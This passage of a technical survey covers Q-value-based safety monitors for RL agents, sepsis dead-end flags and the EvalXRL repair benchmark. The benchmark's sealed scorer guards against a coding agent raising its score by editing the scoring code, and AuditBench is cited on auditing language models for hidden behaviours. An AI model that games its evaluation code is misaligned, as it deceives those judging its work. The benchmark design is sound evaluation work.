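| False alarms, average | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| False alarms, lower end | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Steps of warning, upper end | 104.5 | 74.2 | 3.1 |
| Steps of warning, average | 96.5 | 62.7 | 2.9 |
| Steps of warning, lower end | 83.4 | 50.8 | 3.0 |

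The violation counts are for the upper-end rule, and the steps of warning are averages. Zolfagharian and colleagues recommend the upper-end rule because it usually gives the earliest warning. In Cart-Pole, though, using the average instead shortens the warning by only eight of about 104 steps and removes nine of the 11 false alarms, which many developers would consider a good trade.

The highway results are much weaker. The monitor missed 19 collisions, and some of its alarms came only one step before impact. With 40 correct alarms and 46 false ones, fewer than half the alarms would be right. The reported accuracy scores are better than this and would be consistent with about 12 false alarms. The count of 46 probably includes every safe episode in which the alarm ever went off, even if the estimate later fell, so it is the relevant count if the first alarm triggers the brakes.

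The average highway alarm under the lower-end rule also came at step 3.6, compared with step 4.0 under the upper-end rule. Within an episode, the lower end of an interval can't reach 50% before the upper end does, so the two averages must cover different episodes. A fair comparison of warning times would include only the collisions that every rule predicted.

The agents in these tests failed often, in 6% to 13% of episodes. In Cart-Pole, 11 of 901 safe episodes caused a false alarm. At that rate, an agent that fails once in 10,000 episodes would produce about 120 false alarms for every real violation.

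### Why Q-values can give a warning

In all three tasks, a violation reduces the return, though not always through an explicit penalty:

- In Cart-Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step and pays nothing for leaving the track, but the episode ends. At γ = 0.99, 100 more steps are worth 63 and 20 more steps are worth 18, so a correct Q-value works like a countdown.
- Crossing the border in Mountain-Car brings a reward of −200. If the crossing lies 74 steps ahead, this lowers a correct Q-value by about 95 at γ = 0.99, or 19 groups at the chosen d of 5.
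- A highway collision costs 10, but the researchers then rescaled all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. If the rescaling was linear, every step without a collision brings at least 0.95 and a collision brings almost nothing. Most of the cost then comes from losing later rewards, as in Cart-Pole.

A greedy agent that correctly predicts a violation will choose a better action if one is available. So when a violation occurs, either the agent could no longer avoid it or some of its Q-values were wrong. The monitor can work in both cases because it only has to detect Q-values like those that preceded past violations.

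In Mountain-Car, the monitor may have relied on impossible Q-values. Returns there can only range from about −400 to 0, so with d = 1,000 every correct Q-value would round up to 0 and all states would form a single group. But Zolfagharian and colleagues report that values of d from 0.5 to 1,000 gave the highest accuracy after training, which suggests that the network sometimes output values above 0 or below −1,000. A developer who noticed this would have good reason to repair the agent before building a monitor for it.

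If the reward omits a hazard, such as the close passes to cyclists mentioned earlier, correct Q-values don't directly reflect it, but the monitor might still detect it indirectly. If most close passes happened at high speed, and high speed went with high Q-values, the forest could learn to associate high Q-values with danger, because its labels come from the developer and not from the reward. But it would then also raise false alarms on empty roads.

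Cart-Pole is a partial test of this. A falling pole also ends the episode and loses the agent as much reward as leaving the track, but only leaving the track counts as a violation. The monitor predicted all 99 violations, but Zolfagharian and colleagues don't report how often the pole fell, so it is unclear how well the monitor distinguishes violations from falls. They also didn't train an agent whose reward was unaffected by violations.

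### What an alarm doesn't explain

An alarm is mainly useful for debugging because it shows which moments to examine, but it doesn't identify the cause of the danger. A developer can find out which groups raised the probability, but a label such as (7, 6) doesn't describe anything on the road. Zolfagharian and colleagues explained individual alarms using the positions and speeds of the vehicles. In one highway episode, the agent moved to the right-hand lane and sped up, and a slower car appeared ahead. The estimated risk began to rise at step 12 and passed 50% at step 14. The images show that the agent was driving too fast, but not why its network ranked braking too low.

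The researchers also didn't compare their monitor with one that uses the raw state. They argue that raw states would require a larger model that needs more computation. This is plausible for Highway Driving, where a state has 15 numbers and the network has five outputs. In Mountain-Car, however, the state has only two numbers, and the monitor replaced them with 13,171 groups.

In the standard versions of Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car, only the starting state is random, and the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. The starting state therefore determines the whole episode, and a developer with a simulator could predict every violation by running the agent from that state. So the perfect scores in these two tasks are weak evidence that Q-values give a better warning than the state does.

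When developers know which physical quantity matters, they can monitor it directly. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a safety filter for a deep Q-learning agent that merges onto a highway. The filter measures the distance to the nearest vehicle and replaces the agent's action if that distance is too small. The agent does not need to be retrained, and the reason for each replacement is obvious.

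### Labelled failures and changed conditions

Training the monitor requires examples of failure. Its training data included 215 unsafe episodes for Cart-Pole, 279 for Mountain-Car and 222 for Highway Driving. If an agent failed once in 10,000 episodes, collecting 215 failures would take more than two million episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest using failures from late in the agent's training, but the agent had different weights then, and so different Q-values.

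Some robot monitors avoid the problem by learning only from successful runs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports that one such method, which does not use Q-values, reached a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of failures and successes classified correctly.

In the SMARLA tests, the training and test episodes came from the same agent and the same simulator. In new conditions, the agent may reach groups of states that were absent from the monitor's training data. The developer can then stop the agent or ignore those groups. Zolfagharian and colleagues ignored them because there were few. A more serious problem is that unfamiliar states can have familiar Q-values. In the mirror-image corridor, the network outputs about 9 for going right just before the agent steps into the pit. The monitor would place this state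 in a group it had learned to classify as safe.

Raising an alarm for every unfamiliar input would cause many false alarms, because agents can often cope with small changes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested monitors on robot tasks with changes such as fruit or a pan added to the background. A monitor based on the policy's uncertainty raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two monitors that detected unusual observations. These robots don't use Q-values either, but a developer could try a similar approach by training several Q-networks and checking where they disagree.

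### Turning a Q-value into a probability of death

Q-values in a driving task combine danger with speed, lane position and everything else in the reward. They are much easier to interpret if the reward measures only danger. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of reward for patients in intensive care. It defines a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

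Their reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step, with γ = 1. The return is therefore −1 if the patient eventually dies and 0 if they recover, so the expected return is minus the probability of death. With γ = 0.9, a death that is certain but ten steps away would have a value of only −0.35 and would look like a 35% risk.

The optimal Q-value assumes the best possible treatment from the next step on. Minus this value is thus the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a. The Bellman equation breaks it down by what can happen next:

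- The patient dies immediately, with probability F. The reward is −1.
- With probability P, the patient enters a dead-end. The reward is 0, but every later treatment has a value of −1.
- If the patient recovers, both the reward and all later values are 0.
- The patient may enter any other state and still die despite the best later treatment. The total probability of this is M.

Adding these gives

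$$-Q_D^*(s,a) = P(s,a) + F(s,a) + M(s,a)$$

Suppose 10% of patients die immediately after a treatment, 20% enter a dead-end, 30% recover, and 40% enter a state where one patient in four dies even with the best care. The treatment's Q-value is −(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.25) = −0.4, so at least 40% of these patients will die. A state is a dead-end exactly when every available treatment has a Q-value of −1.

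Fatemi and colleagues trained a second Q-network with a reward of +1 for recovery. If every patient either dies or recovers, its correct values equal the first network's plus 1, so in theory it adds no information. But both networks make errors, and requiring both to indicate danger reduces false alarms.

### Warning flags for patients with sepsis

The researchers trained both networks with Double DQN on the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. Doctors' decisions were grouped into 25 categories, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. A separate network summarised each patient's history of 44 measurements, averaged over four-hour periods.

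A patient's state got a red flag if the median Q-value over the 25 treatments was at or below −0.25 in the first network and 0.75 in the second. On patients held back for testing, the results were:

| Hours before the last record | Red flags, patients who died | Red flags, survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Red flags were therefore rare among survivors, but 78% of the patients who died had no red flag four hours before the episode ended. Of those who died, 17.6% had a yellow flag, which uses looser thresholds.

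Fatemi and colleagues describe the 2.7% at 48 hours as patients who had already entered an unavoidable dead-end, but the red-flag threshold doesn't support this. A true dead-end requires a value of −1 for every treatment, while a red flag requires only an estimated risk of 25% for about half of the treatments, so one of the others might still save the patient. They say elsewhere that nobody should treat red flags as exact dead-ends, and that doctors should never use them alone to withhold care.

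They also conclude that more than 12% of the treatments given to these patients 24 hours before death were harmful. But a treatment's Q-value also depends on how ill the patient already is. If all 25 treatments had a value of −0.3, each would get a flag, although none would be worse than the others. To show harm, a developer has to compare the chosen treatment with a better one.

Fatemi and colleagues made such a comparison for 151 patients around the time of their first flag and found that the treatments given had clearly lower estimated values than the fifth-best option. However, the evidence that other options were better comes from the same networks, and nobody knows how these patients would have fared under another treatment.

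### The limits of hospital records

Doctors often see signs of danger that a database doesn't contain. If they give the highest drug doses to the patients who look worst, a network may treat deaths caused by the illness as effects of the drug. In these data, "death" refers to a patient's last record, which can come hours or days before biological death, and includes cases in which the patient asked to stop treatment or staff disconnected life support. The Q-values may therefore also partly predict decisions to end treatment. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the flags at another hospital or ask doctors to review the flagged treatments.

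*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) predicted the whole distribution of returns and based its warnings on the average of the worst outcomes. It also added a penalty that keeps the network from overestimating treatments that rarely appear in the data. On 6,188 patients from a newer database, the method warned on average about ten hours earlier than the original method. It scored 0.79 at separating patients who died from survivors, compared with 0.66 for the original, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

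The improvement probably comes from better estimates rather than from the focus on bad outcomes. Since each return is either −1 or 0, a 5% risk of death gives an average of −0.5 over the worst tenth of outcomes, and a 6% risk gives −0.6. With a perfect network, this average would rank these patients in the same order as the average over all outcomes, but it would be −1 for every patient whose risk was above 10% and so could not separate them. Adding only the penalty to the original method raised its score to 0.77.

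The four-hour averages in the 2021 study may also distort cause and effect. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined insulin treatment in real intensive-care records. When a blood-sugar reading and the insulin change that followed it fell into the same period, grouping the data by period put more than 70% of these pairs in the wrong order.

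Frost and colleagues then trained agents on data from 30 simulated patients with diabetes. All agents trained on four-hour periods did worse than the policy that produced the data. Tests on the processed records didn't reveal this because they predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the agents achieved. These agents chose treatments instead of issuing warnings, so the figures don't apply directly to the sepsis flags. They do show that a Q-function can look accurate on records that misrepresent what happened.

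Such problems can go unnoticed for a long time. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of reinforcement learning from medical records and found that 45 tested their agents only on past data, while three ran a trial with patients. *DeepEN* (2025), which describes an agent that recommends tube feeding in intensive care, found that patients with higher predicted returns died less often in hospital. This is good evidence that the agent's values separate sicker patients from healthier ones, but it doesn't show that following its advice would prevent deaths.

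### Separate Q-functions for safety

Several recent monitors also use a value function trained specifically for safety. *RECREG* (2026) keeps separate Q-tables for the task and for safety, so changing the task reward doesn't change what the safety values mean. It estimates safety over a limited number of future steps.

*TAIL-Safe* (2026), a monitor for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations, also replaces the usual sum of rewards. It gives each step a safety score h, which is negative if the step violates a requirement, and carries the worst score backwards:

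$$Q(s,a) = \min\big(h(s,a),\ \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big)$$

Suppose three successive steps score 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2, with γ = 0.9. The ordinary discounted sum is 0.5 + 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.70, which is positive despite the violation at the last step. Using the minimum instead gives the three steps values of −0.16, −0.18 and −0.2. The negative value at the first step therefore signals a likely failure two steps later.

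These values are estimates and can be wrong. A developer who has a model of the environment can use it to check them. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates several steps ahead from the agent's learned Q-table and intervenes if the agent is heading for an unsafe state. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared two kinds of safety filter on two simulated robot tasks. The filter that relied on learned safety values greatly reduced violations, while the one that simulated each action's consequences prevented all of them.

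## Testing whether explanations help repair a faulty agent

A monitor can warn a developer that an agent is about to crash, but it doesn't fix the agent. Few studies have measured whether explanations help developers do that. In the Space Invaders study, participants picked an agent's flaw from a list but didn't repair it. The researchers who used reward components to repair agents had developed the methods themselves and didn't compare the repairs with debugging without those methods.

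### What ratings, faithfulness scores and predictions leave out

Researchers usually evaluate an explanation by asking people how satisfied they are with it, measuring how faithfully it reproduces the agent's behaviour, or testing whether people can predict what the agent will do. An explanation can do well on any of these measures without helping anyone repair the agent.

The Ms. Pacman comparison by Towers and colleagues supports Gyevnar and Towers's objection to ratings. People rated their understanding of the written action descriptions at 3.50 out of 5 and of the training videos at 3.56, but they identified the agent's goal almost twice as often with the videos.

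Faithfulness scores have a different weakness. A decision tree that picks the same action as the agent in 99% of states may pick a different action in the 1% where the agent crashes. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can leave out the cause. If an agent goes left because its Q-value for left is 1 and its Q-value for right is 0.081, those numbers explain the choice but not why the value for right is so low.

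Prediction tests are closer to what a developer needs, but correctly predicting an agent's behavior doesn't reveal its cause. Several faults can make an agent take the smaller of two treasures, and each needs a different repair.

Rachum and colleagues therefore propose that understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it when it breaks. They concede that this standard is also incomplete. Explanations have other uses, such as helping people decide how far to trust an agent, and a method could lead to good repairs without improving anyone's understanding.

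### How the proposed benchmark would score a repair

Their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, uses a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, run programs and edit code. The coding agent receives a deliberately broken reinforcement learning agent and one explanation method. It can apply the method repeatedly, change the code and retrain the broken agent before submitting a repair. It never has to name the fault, because the score depends only on how well the repaired agent performs:

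$$\text{score} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}\right)$$

Here P is average performance, and the clean agent is one without the fault. If the clean agent averages 10, the broken one 1 and the repaired one 8.2, the score is 7.2/9 = 0.8. If coding agents without an explanation method average 0.6 on the same fault, the difference of 0.2 is credited to the method. If a repair makes the agent fall into pits and average −2, the raw score is −0.33, which clipping raises to 0. Rachum and colleagues plan to report the raw score too, so that readers can see when a repair made the agent worse.

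The coding agent works without internet access. A separate sealed program holds an untouched copy of the environment and calculates the score, so the coding agent can't raise its score by editing the scoring code.

The candidate environments and faults are:

- **Treasure Grid** is a 6-by-6 grid with large treasures worth 10, small ones worth 1 and pits that cost 5. The faults are reward clipping, a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, a cut in the large reward from 10 to 1.5, and a step penalty that makes the agent hover near small treasures.
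- **Datacenter Cooling** has a reward that combines energy cost, safe temperatures and equipment wear. The faults are the move from summer to winter, the sensor that reads 5°C too high, and the agent that keeps switching its settings.
- **Traffic Light Control** covers several junctions. One fault is the move to rush-hour traffic. In the other, the agent switches the lights back and forth, which increases the number of cars passing per second while the queues grow.

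The cooling agent can choose any setting within a range, so a developer would have to reduce the settings to a fixed list before using a standard Q-network to control the cooling.

Rachum and colleagues plan to begin with three or four explanation methods, including reward decomposition and saliency maps, and two controls. In one control, the coding agent gets no explanation method, and in the other it gets a plain description of the fault. With four methods, two controls, nine faults and at least six runs of each combination, the benchmark would need at least 324 repair sessions.

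The researchers have three hypotheses. First, they expect different methods to help with different faults, so no single ranking of the methods will hold for every fault. Second, they expect that a coding agent will sometimes fail to repair a fault fully even when it knows what the fault is, because fixing a fault can be harder than diagnosing it. Third, they predict that for at least one fault, at least one method will lead to worse repairs than those made without an explanation.

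The paper presents a design but no results. Rachum and colleagues say their immediate next step is a pilot run, but no pilot results seem to have appeared.

### A short-sighted agent

The discount-factor fault shows how Q-values can help with a repair. Suppose an agent in Treasure Grid stands one step from a small treasure on its left and five steps from a large one on its right, and taking either treasure ends the episode. The small treasure is worth 1 at any discount factor, because the first step's reward isn't discounted. The large treasure comes four steps later, so it is worth 10 × 0.99⁴ = 9.61 to a healthy agent but only 10 × 0.3⁴ = 0.081 to the faulty one, which therefore goes left.

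As with a faulty reward, comparing predictions with returns won't expose the fault, since 0.081 is the correct value at γ = 0.3. But the Q-values along the route to the large treasure do give it away. These are the correct values of moving towards the treasure, for the healthy agent and three faulty ones:

| Steps to the large treasure | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy agent | 9.61 | 9.70 | 9.80 | 9.90 | 10 |
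| Discount factor of 0.3 | 0.081 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 3 | 10 |
| Rewards clipped to 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Large reward cut to 1.5 | 1.44 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.49 | 1.5 |

In the short-sighted agent, the value more than triples with each step. A developer can calculate the discount factor from the value at five steps, because (0.081/10)^(1/4) = 0.3. If the network's estimate were 0.05 too high, the result would be only 0.34.

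A correct explanation can also lead to the wrong repair here. A developer who sees that the agent undervalues the large treasure might raise its reward to 200. The agent would then go right from five steps away, where the treasure would be worth 1.62, but left again from six steps away, where it would be worth only 0.49. Restoring the discount factor to 0.99 fixes the choice at every distance in the grid.

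### Faults that accurate Q-values hide

With clipped rewards, the agent also goes left, but its Q-values rise smoothly towards the treasure and look normal. A developer can find this fault only by noticing that the values end at 1 when the treasure is worth 10. If someone has mistakenly set the large reward to 1.5 in the environment itself, comparing the Q-value with the recorded reward doesn't reveal the fault, because both are 1.5 at the last step. The developer has to know that the reward should have been 10.

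The table also shows that cutting the large reward to 1.5 doesn't change the agent's choice in this layout, because 1.44 is still more than 1. The broken and clean agents would perform equally well, so the repair score would be 0 divided by 0. The reward fault would matter if the agent could collect several small treasures or the same one repeatedly. But letting the agent collect both treasures would make the short-sightedness fault matter less, because the agent would take the small treasure first and then walk to the large one, losing very little.

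When a sensor drifts, the network calculates Q-values for the wrong state. Suppose a data centre is at 22°C but its sensor reads 27°C. The network outputs −2 for strong cooling, which would be correct at 27°C. At 22°C, strong cooling wastes energy and the return is −3. A developer who compares predictions with returns will see the error of 1, but it will look like an ordinary error in the network's value estimates. To find the cause, the developer has to check the sensor against another thermometer.

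A coding agent might restore the faulty agent's performance without finding the sensor fault. If it retrains the agent with the sensor still reading 5°C too high, the network can learn to respond to a reading of 27°C with the settings that suit 22°C. The repair score could then be close to 1, as long as the scoring environment has the same sensor fault. When a technician replaces the sensor, the agent will cool too little. A high repair score is good evidence that the agent works under the tested conditions, but weaker evidence that anyone has understood the fault.

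### Why the benchmark needs a coding agent without explanations

Rachum and colleagues give the coding agent the full source code and training settings. The agent may well find a discount factor of 0.3 by reading the settings, and then no explanation method can add anything. Without the control, a saliency map supplied in that session would seem to have led to the repair. The winter and rush-hour faults are better tests in this respect, because the code has no bug to find.

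Language models' training data may also include descriptions of common bugs. The control has the same advantage, so subtracting its score removes most of the effect. Rachum and colleagues also plan to test whether a coding agent can guess the bug before it sees the environment, and to add unusual combinations of faults.

Audits of language models show that an extra tool doesn't always help. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that an investigating agent identified hidden behaviours in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, but in 22.3% when the agent also had a tool that altered the model's activations to make the model more honest. *Pando* (2026) reports that when models explained their behaviour faithfully, questioning them worked at least as well as every method that inspected their internals.

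Small benefits will be hard to detect. If repair scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the mean scores of two groups of six runs has a standard error of 0.17, so random variation could easily hide a real benefit of 0.2. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 72 runs per group. Rachum and colleagues plan to use the pilot to decide how many runs they need.

### Whether the results would apply to people

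Coding agents are much cheaper to test than developers. They also increasingly do debugging work themselves, so the results would be useful even if they applied only to coding agents. Rachum and colleagues don't assume the results will apply to people, and they suggest interviewing about 12 experienced programmers to compare them with the coding agents.

They expect that if a method doesn't help a coding agent, it is unlikely to help a person, because the coding agent reads explanations literally. This is plausible for text and numbers, but doubtful for videos and pictures. A coding agent working through a text interface may get little from the kind of video that worked best for people in the Ms. Pacman comparison, but it could search a table of 10,000 Q-values that a person would find tedious to read.

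Each coding agent receives a folder with papers, code, instructions and examples, so a well-written guide could also raise a method's score without any change to the method. Rachum and colleagues propose testing a short and a detailed version of the same folder.

Letting users apply a method repeatedly also doesn't guarantee better results. Rachum and colleagues cite a study in which people who watched fixed HIGHLIGHTS clips had more correct first ideas about an agent than people who could search for their own. The searchable version helped more only after people had checked and revised their ideas.

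### Diagnosing faults during training

Developers have already tested one debugging tool. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, describe a program that monitors an agent while it trains and displays a warning, with possible causes and remedies, when something looks wrong. Its checks include:

- recomputing the Q-learning targets and comparing them with those the program uses
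- checking that the program updates the target network at the right times
- detecting large changes in the network's outputs between two updates
- detecting an exploration rate that falls too quickly
- looking for repeated states and persistently low rewards in the last fifth of training.

Further checks cover the network's weights, gradients and activations.

To test RLExplorer on real mistakes, Bouchoucha and colleagues searched the programming forum Stack Overflow. From 426 posts, they found 11 with faults they could reproduce, for a total of 12 faults. They counted a diagnosis as correct if it agreed with the answer the poster had accepted. RLExplorer correctly diagnosed ten of the 12 faults (83%), but with so few faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%. Ten of the posts used deep Q-learning, and in those it missed only one fault, a missing ReLU in a network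 for Pong. Monitoring increased training time by 16% on average.

RLExplorer also warned about problems that the posts didn't mention. Bouchoucha and colleagues judged these to be related to the main fault, but they acknowledge that they couldn't measure the false-alarm rate properly. Running the tool on programs known to work would measure it directly.

The short-sighted agent would pass the check on Q-learning targets if the tool recomputed them with the developer's own γ of 0.3. It might fail the check for persistently low rewards, since it collects a reward of 1 when 10 is available, but that warning would not identify the discount factor as the cause.

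Bouchoucha and colleagues also ran a study with 15 people who develop reinforcement learning systems. They inserted five faults into a short deep Q-learning program for Cart-Pole. Two concerned the network's initial weights and biases. The other three were choosing actions with the target network, never updating that network, and reducing exploration too quickly. Participants searched for the faults for 15 minutes without the tool, then for 10 more with it.

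On average, participants diagnosed 0.87 faults by themselves and another 3.13 with RLExplorer. Six people found nothing without the tool, and seven had found all five faults by the end. However, everyone used RLExplorer second, after 15 minutes with the same program. A group that spent the last ten minutes without the tool would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra time and familiarity. Bouchoucha and colleagues had also marked where the faults were in the code, so the study doesn't show how well the tool helps people locate them. It also didn't measure whether participants could repair the agent.

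### Repairing an agent without retraining it

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, did measure performance after a repair. Their method, LEGIBLE, extracts rules from a deep Q-learning agent, extends them to similar situations and makes the agent follow the ones that help. The weights don't change. It has four steps:

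1. The agent plays 600 episodes. An algorithm looks for short rules that describe which actions the agent takes and which ones get the lowest Q-value. It keeps rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of cases.
2. The developer supplies relationships that should hold in the task, such as the fact that Pac-Man's maze works the same way in every direction. From "don't go north if there is a wall to the north", the algorithm then produces the equivalent rules for east, south and west.
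3. The agent plays with each set of related rules. If exactly one rule prescribing an action applies, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the algorithm sets the Q-values of all forbidden actions to minus infinity and the agent chooses the highest one left.
4. The algorithm combines the rule sets that significantly improve the reward, adding each one only if the total rises further.

Suppose the Q-values are 3.0 for north, 3.4 for east, 2.1 for south and 2.8 for west, and there is a wall to the east. The original agent walks into the wall. With the rule, it goes north.

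A rule set that raises the reward also helps to explain a weakness, because it shows that the agent learned something in one situation but didn't apply it in an equivalent one. In two Pac-Man levels, agents had learned not to go north when there was a wall and no food in that direction. In at least one of the levels, their corresponding rules for other directions had unnecessary conditions.

Tappler and colleagues tested LEGIBLE on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, with five agents for each. They also trained the agents for twice as long to see whether that would bring the same improvement. These are the average total rewards in five of the tasks:

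| Task | Original agents | Longer training | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,023.6 | 1,018.4 | 1,268.9 |
| Pac-Man, original size | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

Rules improved the average reward in all 11 tasks and always beat longer training. In Pac-Man, the gains ranged from 20% to 52%. The paper's conclusion gives a maximum gain of 273%, but the averages in the table imply 303% for the fast highway task. The smaller number may be the average of the five agents' individual gains.

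It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from extracting rules from the agent. Tappler and colleagues also tried random rules with lengths and conditions similar to those of LEGIBLE's rules. In Pac-Man, the random rules rarely revealed a weakness, while 8% to 16% of LEGIBLE's rule sets did. But in three of the driving tasks, random rules revealed more weaknesses than LEGIBLE's. On the standard highway, 14% of the random rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with 5% of LEGIBLE's, a share that chance alone could produce at the 0.05 significance threshold.

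Tappler and colleagues suggest that the relationships they supplied may not have suited these tasks well. One relationship treats left and right lane changes as equivalent, which would be wrong if the reward favours the right-hand lane, as it did in the highway studies of reward decomposition.

A developer who adds such rules should also stop using the agent's Q-values as forecasts, because they estimate returns under the original policy. If the rules keep the agent from walking into walls later in the episode, actual returns will usually be higher than the Q-values.

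LEGIBLE is best suited to agents that behave well in some situations and badly in equivalent ones. The short-sighted agent makes the same mistake in every direction, so rotating its rules would only produce more rules for taking small treasures. The study usefully compared LEGIBLE with longer training, but not with a developer who writes the rules by hand. A developer who can tell the algorithm that walls work the same way in all four directions could also forbid the agent to walk into them, without extracting anything from the network.
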